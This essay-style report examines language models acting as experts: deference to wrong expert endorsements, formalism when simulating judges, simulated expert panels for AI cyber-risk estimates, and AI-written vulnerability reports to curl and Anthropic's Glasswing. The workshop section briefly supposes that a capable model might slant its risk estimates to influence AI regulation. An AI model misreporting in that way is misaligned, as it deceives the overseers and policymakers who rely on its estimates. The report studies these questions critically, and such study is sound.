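Phi-4-Reasoning answered 69.5% of the MedQA questions correctly on its own and only 31.6% when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. Wrong endorsements also lowered accuracy on legal questions. A small DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points when an undergraduate law student endorsed a wrong answer and by 27.0 when senior legal counsel did. Models trained to reason at length were about as susceptible as the others. Some models also became more confident in their wrong answers, though Gemma 3's confidence on MedQA hardly changed.

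Phi-4 is an exception, since a physician's wrong endorsement raised its accuracy. Without an endorsement, it had answered only 29.2% of the questions correctly, not much better than guessing among four options. A wrong endorsement can't add medical knowledge, so this baseline score probably understated Phi-4's medical ability. This makes some of the reported changes from the baseline unreliable, but it doesn't explain why a physician's error lowered accuracy so much more than a student's in most of the other models.

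Mammen and colleagues also identified a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponded to high expertise. Accuracy improved in every model they considered when they subtracted this direction during questions that included misleading endorsements. This is better evidence about mechanism than a list of keywords, because they changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. It does not show that the models became better at judging experts, since a model that ignored everyone's advice would also improve on this test.

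Deferring to a physician is often sensible. If a is the share of physicians' endorsements that are right, Phi-4-Reasoning's average change in accuracy on MedQA would be

change = a × 28.6 − (1 − a) × 37.9

which is positive whenever physicians are right more than 57% of the time. The gravitational-wave physicists whom Collins studied used reputation too, when they ignored a paper by an author they had never heard of. But they used it to decide what deserved their attention. An expert who has already worked through a question should give the title of the person offering another answer much less weight, and Phi-4-Reasoning abandoned many answers that it could get right on its own.

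### Judges, law students and GPT-4o

Court cases allow a similar test because researchers can change a precedent (an earlier decision on the same legal point) or the sympathetic details of a case and keep the rest the same. Legal scholars call judges formalists if they decide cases by following rules and precedents. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to fairness, sympathy and the social context.

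In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a real war-crimes case from an international tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite law schools. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy and not with the precedent, while the students' decisions showed the opposite pattern.

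Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o. Its decisions followed the precedent regardless of the defendant's character, as the students' had. Posner and Saran then tried to make it decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. None of these attempts worked. GPT-4o sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

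*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) attributes the formalism to something deep in GPT-4o's architecture. The model Claude wrote this summary of the study, and Posner and Saran lightly edited it. The experiment can't show that the architecture is responsible, since it tested a single model from the outside. In his 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued more plausibly that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out the motives and institutional pressures behind the decisions. Law students also learn mostly from opinions, which would explain why they resemble the models.

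The human benchmark is less solid than the contrast suggests. With 31 judges, each version of the precedent had about 15. The 95% margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n₁ + 0.25 ÷ n₂)

when about half of each group affirms the decision. That comes to 35 percentage points, so the precedent could have had a substantial effect on judges that the experiment missed. The precedent was also weak by design. Judges who gave it little weight may have been assessing it correctly, in which case GPT-4o and the students failed to recognize how little a weak precedent counts.

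### A second case and newer models

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges another case, about a car accident connected to both Kansas and Nebraska, and 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. Some judges had to apply a rule under which the law of the place of the accident governs. The others had to apply a looser standard under which the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute governs. The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

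Spamann and Klerman found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. They add in their 2023 summary that the judges somewhat favoured plaintiffs, and that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the rule instead. Because these judges departed from the law without being drawn to the sympathetic party, a simulated judge moved by sympathy would have misrepresented them, though it would have resembled the judges in the war-crimes case.

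Posner and Saran used the accident case in their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state in every condition, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models departed from the law, as judges did. The newest models were therefore even more formalist than GPT-4o had seemed. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. A federal judge would normally have law clerks to research such a technical question, so the judges' mistakes may be weak evidence of how they decide cases in practice.

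*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested much more broadly how models and people handle conflicts between law and justice. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalistic, but they remained far more rigid than people. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'.

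These results suggest that the models' formalism depends heavily on the instruction to apply the law. The models can take justice into account, but they appear to treat the instruction as a choice between law and justice. A judge has to decide how far one should yield to the other in a particular case, and neither instruction includes guidance on how to do that.

The role a model is given also matters. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had 20 models act as jurors with varied personal profiles and consider controversial criminal cases. The simulated jurors held on to first impressions, and their decisions followed ideology and affinity with the defendant. An emotional statement by the defendant could help or hurt. These results resemble findings about human jurors, but the personal profiles and emotional statements encouraged the models much more strongly to depart from the law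 than Posner and Saran's case did. The simulated trials also replaced testimony and cross-examination with a single statement by the defendant.

Models also give very different advice where the law leaves a choice open. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions by five AI systems about whether to break a contract when a better opportunity arises and damages can fully compensate the other party. With no attorney role in the prompt, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were advising, not deciding cases, but a lawyer who consulted only one of them would not see that another might recommend the opposite.

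### The text of a rule and its purpose

A formalist need not read rules literally, because the purpose of a rule can be a legitimate reason for interpreting it one way. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether models weigh text and purpose as people do. One of their examples is a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent noisy pets from disturbing customers:

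| Who comes in | Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| A disabled man with a quiet service dog | Yes | No |
| A woman with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| A man having lunch with a friend | No | No |

The scenarios vary text and purpose independently, so each can have a separate effect on the verdict. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) rated how far they agreed that the person in each scenario had broken the rule. Half of the comparison used scenarios already online, and half used new ones written after the models' training data ended.

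Both text and purpose influenced every model's ratings on the old and new scenarios. The coefficient for text, which measures how much breaking the letter of the rule raised the rating, was 3.08 for people on the old scenarios and 2.78 on the new ones. For the models, it ranged from just over 3.08 to just under 4.2 on the old scenarios and from about 2.6 to 3.5 on the new ones. The drop was small in people and larger in the models. The researchers had not expected it in people, and memorizing published answers would not explain why the models showed it too.

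Later experiments brought the total to 13 models and changed the system prompt and the numbers on the rating scale, but the effects of text and purpose remained. More reasoning effort made no detectable difference to most models, though GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat more weight to purpose. Nunes and colleagues inferred the standards from the models' verdicts, so their method avoids the weakness in the news study's keywords.

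Nunes and colleagues also tested whether telling a model to hurry changed its judgments in the way time pressure changes people's. Some models ignored the instruction. Smaller models were more likely to copy the human pattern, but did so inconsistently. The researchers argue that ignoring the instruction can be the competent response, because it doesn't reduce the time a model has. By this reasoning, a simulation could match people more closely by copying a limitation it doesn't have.

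The human sample came from the general public, so the experiments show that models share ordinary people's concept of a rule, but not that they interpret statutes as judges do. The models' answers varied less than people's, even after the researchers adjusted each model's randomness to match human variation as closely as possible. GPT-4o's standard deviation was 0.57, compared with 1.16 for people.

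These results fit the finding that models ignore sympathy. The service dog changes whether the man did what the rule was meant to prevent, while a war-crimes defendant's pleasant character has no bearing on the legal issue in the appeal. Models can therefore interpret a rule flexibly and still disregard legally irrelevant facts.

### Should a simulated judge copy real ones?

According to the summary of Posner and Saran's first study, experienced judges depart from strict formalism so often that their departures must be an essential part of judging. If judges are better at the job than students, a model that decides like a student would be missing something. This argument works only if experience improved the particular habit the experiment measured. Experience might make someone a much better judge of witnesses or trial procedure but leave them as easily swayed by a likeable defendant as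 anyone else.

The accident case also weakens the argument, since the judges' departures from the law in that case did not favour the sympathetic party. Such a departure can be a considered use of discretion, a response to something irrelevant or a mistake, and only the first is a form of expertise. The experiments recorded the judges' decisions, which are not enough to show which of these occurred.

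Judges disagree about the official standard. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes Justice William Brennan's view that sensitivity to one's intuitive and passionate responses is a desirable part of judging, and Justice Robert Jackson's comparison of the dispassionate judge to Santa Claus. A judge who shared Brennan's view would consider some response to sympathetic facts good practice and GPT-4o's lack of response a legal error.

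Researchers could get closer to an answer by showing judges both versions of the war-crimes case and asking whether the defendant's character should affect the outcome. If most judges said no, the effect of sympathy would be a bias by their own standards. A model that checks draft opinions should then avoid the bias, while one that predicts appeals should reproduce it, as with the cliff at p = 0.05.

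*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that producing the words of an interpretation is not enough to make it a legitimate legal act, and that advocates of using language models for legal interpretation have no plausible account of what else is needed. None of these experiments could settle this objection, because it would apply even to a model that matched every judge's vote and reasons.

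## Simulated expert panels in risk estimation

Researchers can compare a model's verdicts with those of medical reviewers, news raters and judges. Risk analysts, however, often need numbers that nobody has recorded, such as the chance that a criminal group with an AI system could break into a small company. They usually ask a panel of experts for estimates, but panels are slow and expensive, so some analysts have started using language models to simulate the experts instead.

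### Why AI risk models need expert numbers

A risk model splits a danger into parts that people can estimate separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, each with the form

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step of an attack, such as getting into the network and running malicious code. The analysts estimate each factor for attacks made without AI, then for attacks aided by AI systems of increasing ability. They define ability by the hardest task a system can solve on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

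Benchmarks can show that an AI capability exists but not how often criminals would use it, and no measurement links success on a benchmark task to a number of attackers. Incident records rarely specify what AI contributed. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe reliance on expert judgment as partly a way to compensate for these gaps.

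Suitable experts need to understand both AI and the danger in question, and few people do. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for their study of ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range, a confidence level and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, in two rounds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate that this work takes up to a month of part-time effort for a single risk model. Human experts therefore estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine risk models.

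Larger panels exist, but they have addressed broader questions. In Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a panel of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities.

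### The Delphi process

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi process in the 1950s. It usually works like this:

1. A facilitator gives every expert the same background material and the same question.
2. Each expert works alone and writes down an estimate with reasons.
3. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, including the reasons behind unusual answers.
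4. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle.
5. The facilitator combines the final estimates, for example by taking the median.

Suppose five engineers estimate the chance that someone on a hospital's network could change a dose on an infusion pump. Four say 10%. The fifth says 60%, because the manufacturer prints the default password in the manual. That gives the other four a good reason to raise their estimates. If the fifth engineer instead drops to 20% to fit in, the panel will agree more closely, but its estimate will be worse.

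Murray and colleagues used a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which the experts meet to discuss their first estimates. For each quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Asking for these four answers in this order is meant to reduce overconfidence.

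### Replacing the panel with a model

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had language models play both the experts and the facilitator. In simplified notation,

estimate of expert j in round r = model(question, evidence, persona j, summary of round r − 1)

For the cyber questions, the five personas were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each received the same evidence and returned an estimate with reasons, usually including a plausible range. A model acting as mediator then summarized the spread and the main arguments without recommending a value. The five revised their estimates, and the researchers took the mean or median. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study this way with GPT-5.1, the run cost about $11 and took 11 minutes.

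### Tests with known answers

The true risks are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on published benchmark results. They hid one AI agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates and descriptions, and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. The tests used a single round and no mediator. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Correlation with true rates, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Claude Opus 4.1 | Average error, GPT-5.1 | Average error, Claude Opus 4.1 | Error from guessing the other agents' average |
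|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. Memorized results don't seem to explain the accuracy. When asked to recall the Cybench scores without seeing the other agents' results, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points and Opus by 13.4.

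The BountyBench correlation is less impressive than it looks, because patching a known flaw is much easier for agents than detecting an unknown one. Guessing the average for each type of task therefore already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, which gave correlations of 0.30 within BountyBench's task types, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. They describe the improvement from these values as a shift from noise to a strong signal, but the negative values can be explained by how someone guesses with little to go on. They will guess near the average of the visible rates, and hiding a high rate lowers that average. If three agents score 10%, 20% and 60%, the other two average 15% when the best agent is hidden and 40% when the worst is.

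Revealing which agents were involved produced most of the improvement, while describing the benchmark hardly helped. The panels probably relied on prior knowledge of models such as GPT-4o, which is useful but very different from knowledge of how many criminals would take up ransomware. Their largest systematic error on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents they were shown, and estimating the risk from future AI requires the same kind of extrapolation.

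The panels' ranges were also too narrow to use as confidence intervals. They contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) likewise found that models' 95% intervals for population statistics were severely overconfident. Its remedy, conformal prediction, adjusts new intervals according to how far earlier ones missed. The method requires similar questions with known answers, which are hard to find for catastrophic risks.

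### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies. The first, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), had two expert panels estimate how likely attackers were to develop working malware with AI systems of different abilities, compared with a 25% chance without AI. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the panel with the higher estimates by only 5.0 points, and Opus by 12.8. GPT-5.1 must therefore have differed from the other panel by at least 11.6 points (16.6 − 5.0), so it matched one group of experts much better than the other.

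The second comparison used the nine experts from the ransomware study. The simulated panels' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for counts. This table shows the final medians for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task.

| Quantity | Starting value without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
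| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

The written reasons do not explain the gap between the two models. Every simulated expert mentioned non-technical limits, such as law enforcement or a saturated market, yet the panels' estimates of the number of attackers differed by a factor of 6.5. Lorenz and Fritz had another model sort 1,862 human and simulated explanations into 11 patterns of reasoning. Once the panel and the question were taken into account, these patterns explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates. A simulated expert can therefore give much the same reasons as a real one but reach a very different estimate.

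The third study concerned how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the simulated medians were about 65 millimetres and the human median was 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Adding measurements made after the human study lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%, but the experiment can't show whether that was the right amount.

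### A misread question

The simulated panels disagreed with the human experts on one ransomware question because of its wording. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks, and the background sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five personas in each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000.

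Lorenz and Fritz treat the human reading as the intended one, although the models' reading fits the wording at least as well. When they specified that the amount applied only to victims who pay, every simulated expert's first estimate was within about 6% of $550,000. They count it as an advantage of simulation that a question can be fixed without reconvening a panel. But they rewrote the question after seeing the human answers, so the improved agreement is not an independent test.

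The mediator made things worse in the Opus panel. Only one persona had read the question as the humans did, and its well-founded estimate of $575,000 was far above the others. It cut the estimate to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier and should moderate. Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly guessed that the others had factored the chance of payment into their estimates.

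### Changing the personas

Replacing the five security personas with five identical "superforecasters", skilled in probability rather than security, changed the malware estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus. Lorenz and Fritz did not report results for a panel without personas, which would have shown how much the roles affect the estimates.

The choice of model affected estimates more than the choice of persona. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Final agreement within a simulated panel is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain the answer is, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the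 first-round spread and at disagreement between models instead.

### The ransomware study's own simulation

Murray and colleagues simulated the experts using Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas. The model first analysed what solving the benchmark task would require, then made an estimate and checked it for overconfidence and underconfidence. A second round did not significantly change the quality of the estimates, so the researchers used only one, and the simulated experts had no equivalent of the human workshop.

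The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. That is close, but both groups started from the same baseline figures, and a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far apart two estimates can be. The study includes no figure for how close someone would have come by repeating the baseline each time.

The simulated estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%. The human estimates therefore implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulation may systematically underestimate risk. The companion paper attributes the gap to the model's skeptical assessment of how much success on hacking puzzles would help in real attacks. That assessment might be justified,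 and the study doesn't show which estimates were closer to the truth.

Analysts also cannot simply scale up the simulated estimates. Sonnet's estimates of quantities tended to be lower than those of the nine human experts, but in the later study, Opus's estimate of the number of attackers at the highest level of AI ability was almost six times that of the same experts. The prompts differed as well as the models, but a correction that suited one set-up would have made the other's estimates worse.

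The simulated experts also varied less than the human ones, as the simulated philosophers had, and they expressed uncertainty less consistently. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, and Murray and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation. The humans were an imperfect standard. Their scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, and one of them gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it.

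Human estimates of total risk always rose with the AI system's ability, but simulated ones sometimes fell. This looks like an error, since the prompt explained that the more capable system could also solve all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have been influenced by how relevant each task was to the attack, or may have ranked the tasks' difficulty more accurately than the researchers did. The humans also saw all the tasks together, which made it easier to keep their estimates consistent.

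Narrow ranges can even make AI appear to reduce risk. For quantities, the study fitted a curve to each expert's answers with

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose damage without AI is most likely $500,000 but could range from $100,000 to $5 million, with a mean of about $1.18 million. A simulated expert then says AI raises the most likely damage to $550,000, with a range of $400,000 to $700,000. The mean falls to $550,000, even though the expert thought AI would make a typical attack worse. Murray and colleagues believe this effect helps explain why two of the nine models showed less risk with current AI than without it.

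### How small errors multiply

An error that seems minor in one factor can become serious when eight factors are multiplied together. Suppose human experts expect 20 criminal groups to make 50 attempts each per year. Each attempt has five steps that each succeed 80% of the time, and a successful attack causes $1 million of damage. These figures imply about $328 million of damage per year. If a simulated panel puts every factor 15% lower, its total is about $89 million.

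| Factor | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 17 |
| Attempts per group | 50 | 42.5 |
| Chance of completing all five steps | 0.8⁵ = 0.328 | 0.68⁵ = 0.145 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $0.85 million |
| Expected yearly damage | $328 million | $89 million |

The simulated total is 73% lower, because 0.85⁸ is about 0.27. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, many would have cancelled, and the total would typically have been off by a factor of about 1.5. Errors that share a cause don't cancel, and a model's bias toward skepticism about AI could lower every estimate it produces.

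When quantities have larger errors, multiplying just a few of them can make the result badly wrong. If two factors are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low, or about 11 times smaller than it should be. In the Scalable Delphi results, multiplying the median number of attackers by the median number of attempts gives roughly 12,000 attempted attacks a year for the human experts and 157,500 for Opus, before accounting for the chance of success.

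Close agreement on probabilities is not enough to validate a risk model. Analysts also need to compare the totals and check whether the errors in different factors go in the same direction. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat the factors as independent. Modelling the connections quickly becomes difficult as factors are added, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45.

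### The workshop's arguments

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants were divided on simulated experts. Those who wanted to explore them noted that few people understand both AI and a particular danger, and that consulting those people is expensive. Jackson and colleagues also call recent correlations between simulated and human estimates promising. A cheap simulated panel could estimate thousands of numbers that the analyst would otherwise omit or guess, and could update them whenever a more capable AI system appears.

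One objection to simulated panels is that their estimates are hard to validate. Models are biased towards situations that are well represented in their training data, and different models give inconsistent answers. Using them to estimate the danger from AI is also circular, because the estimating system is built in the same way as the systems under assessment. A capable model might recognize that its answers will influence how people regulate AI and slant them accordingly. None of the comparisons described here tested for that, and agreement with human experts on harmless questions would not rule it out.

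Some participants' concerns would remain even if the estimates were accurate. Policymakers may reasonably hesitate to restrict a product based on a simulated expert's judgement, whereas a human expert has a reputation to lose and can be questioned in public. Jackson and colleagues favour combining simulated estimates with human oversight. They prioritise comparing models over comparing prompts, which fits Lorenz and Fritz's finding that the model matters more than the persona.

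How good risk estimates need to be depends on their use. Two risk models could give different figures for total damage but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, and that may be enough to decide where to spend money. Setting a legal limit on risk requires trustworthy absolute figures. Sonnet's estimates would be risky to use even for ranking, because they sometimes put a more capable AI system below a less capable one.

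### What agreement with experts proves

If a simulated panel agrees with experts about these risks, that is evidence that it simulates them faithfully, but only indirect evidence that its estimates are accurate, because the experts' own accuracy is unknown. A simulation of economic forecasters, by contrast, can eventually be checked against the economy.

The malware study shows how uncertain the human standard can be. Its two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average, so at least one of them must have been wrong by an average of at least 8.3 points. GPT-5.1 came close to one panel, which is reassuring only if that panel was the more accurate one. The agreement is also not independent evidence if the model learned from the same threat reports that the experts had read.

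Lorenz and Fritz recognize this and treat agreement as supporting evidence. They give more weight to accuracy on questions with known answers and to sensible responses to new evidence, and would reject a method that failed on either. These tests are a good way to eliminate bad estimators, but passing them is a less convincing reason to trust one, because predicting an AI agent's benchmark score is so different from predicting criminals' behaviour. The evidence also comes largely from overlapping research groups. Fritz co-wrote the ransomware study, and its lead author, Malcolm Murray, co-wrote the workshop report.

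Some factors in a risk estimate can be tested directly. In an uplift study, researchers give novices access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a task, such as one step of an attack. Human and simulated panels could both predict the result beforehand. If a simulated panel repeatedly predicted as well as the humans, there would be some reason to trust it on questions about that kind of step. Such a study can't measure how many criminals will attempt an attack, which is among the quantities on which the simulated panels have disagreed most with the experts and with each other.

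## Security engineering and red-teaming

A programmer can often check within hours whether a program has a particular flaw, whereas an estimate of how many criminals will attack small companies is hard to check. This lets evaluators separate a language model's ability to find real flaws from its ability to judge which ones matter. Models have become very good at finding flaws. The most detailed evidence about their judgment comes from open-source maintainers, who have to read the models' reports.

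### What a good report contains

Curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, installed about thirty billion times in phones, cars, servers and other devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, often writes about the security reports that strangers send to the project. His *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026) draws on well over a thousand of them.

A good vulnerability report is based on a threat model, which describes who might attack, what access they already have and what the software is supposed to prevent. If the documentation already warns about a behaviour, it probably isn't a vulnerability. The report should include a reproducer, ideally a self-contained program that demonstrates the problem. Its severity rating should reflect how likely real users are to run into the problem and how much harm it would cause. The maintainers must also be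 able to act on the report, so Stenberg asks for a short opening written by a human, the affected versions, a suggested fix and a reporter who stays available for questions.

Here are two invented reports about the infusion pump. Both concern orders that leave the dose blank.

| Norm | Report with only the form | Report that meets the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | "An attacker could compromise patient safety" | Anyone logged in to the ward's ordering system can cause the fault, and the manual says the pump rejects such orders |
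| Reproducible demonstration | A long code excerpt and an account of a failure that nobody has observed | A script that makes version 4.2 show the previous patient's dose every time |
| Severity | "Critical, 9.8 out of 10" | Medium, because a nurse has to confirm the dose on the screen before the pump starts |
| Usable disclosure | Three pages of headings that keep repeating the impact | Three sentences, a list of affected versions and a proposed fix, sent privately to the manufacturer |

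Someone outside the field might well find the first report more impressive. Hackaday's *the curl project drops bug bounties due to ai slop* (2026) describes real submissions like it, which claimed intimidating vulnerabilities and included seemingly clear demonstrations. None held up when a knowledgeable developer looked. Reading each one took a person far longer than the seconds a model had needed to produce it.

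Applying a threat model takes judgment even when everyone agrees on the facts. In one case, curl wrongly accepted a security certificate for a web address that began with a dot. The team fixed the bug but refused to give it a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because the internet's naming system doesn't allow such addresses and an attacker would already have needed privileged access to the victim's machine. The person who reported the bug appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes, and MITRE sided with curl in June 2026. Stenberg also considers how much work an entry creates, since each one prompts security teams around the world to update their software.

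A security engineer has to ask who controls each condition that a harm requires, because an attacker will deliberately bring about any that they can. An epidemiologist might instead estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of all the conditions.

The standard that the curl team applies in practice is only partly written down. The team rates a flaw's severity as low, medium, high or critical, often by comparing it with recent cases. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team doesn't believe in CVSS, the widely used system for scoring vulnerabilities. The experts also change their minds, so no model could match their verdicts perfectly. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, Stenberg recounts confirming a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then deciding that it was just a bug.

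### Curl's experience with AI-written reports

From 2019, curl paid rewards for valid reports. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000, according to Stenberg's announcement of its end. By July 2025 it was in trouble. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) estimates that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop" and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people spent perhaps half an hour or more on each report. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 hours of work on submissions for every real vulnerability (20 reports × 3 people × half an hour).

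In the same months, AI also produced some of the best findings the project had received. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability, apparently the first curl had received from an AI system. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with the AI code analyser ZeroPath. The maintainers made about 50 fixes from that list. The good and bad reports came from different tools and different people, so the underlying models alone can't explain the contrast.

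Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. By Stenberg's account, the invented reports had practically vanished by spring, and 15% to 16% of submissions were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the invented reports began. Better models may explain the change, but so may the end of rewards and the project's two changes to where it accepted reports. Stenberg's informal poll of other projects supports the explanation that models improved. Maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and more than twenty other projects had noticed the same trend, and they had not all changed their rules when curl did.

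The number of reports then became the problem. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July so its members could rest. Since 26 October, it has asked people to submit minor vulnerabilities in public, where others can help assess them.

Two scans of curl's code with Anthropic's models illustrate the newer findings. In May, someone with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had initially withheld from the public because of its skill at finding flaws, ran it on the code. In November, the project received a batch of findings from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. The table gives the maintainers' verdicts on everything the two scans labelled a vulnerability. The November figures come from Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

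| Maintainers' verdict | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

The May report called all five of its findings "confirmed", but three described limitations already in curl's documentation. The November finding that was completely wrong included a recommended change that would have created the weakness it described.

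Stenberg concludes that the November reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to the scanner because curl had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, and other AI tools had already found many of the easier flaws. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page also states that enrolled projects receive reports no human has reviewed.

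At least one finding was serious. In September an Anthropic researcher used the scanner to find a flaw that the curl team confirmed within hours and rated high, its first high-severity flaw since 2023. The team moved its next release forward by two weeks, and Stenberg praised both the report and its reproducer. The team rated the flaw high rather than critical because an attack would depend on several conditions that are very hard to meet in practice. The November batch lacked this kind of reasoning about exposure.

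### Anthropic's public ledger

Curl is a single, unusually well-tested project. Broader evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software, and from the company's public ledger of its findings in free software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reviewed the ledger as of 2 November. By then Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which 7,349 appeared in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks these down.

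| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

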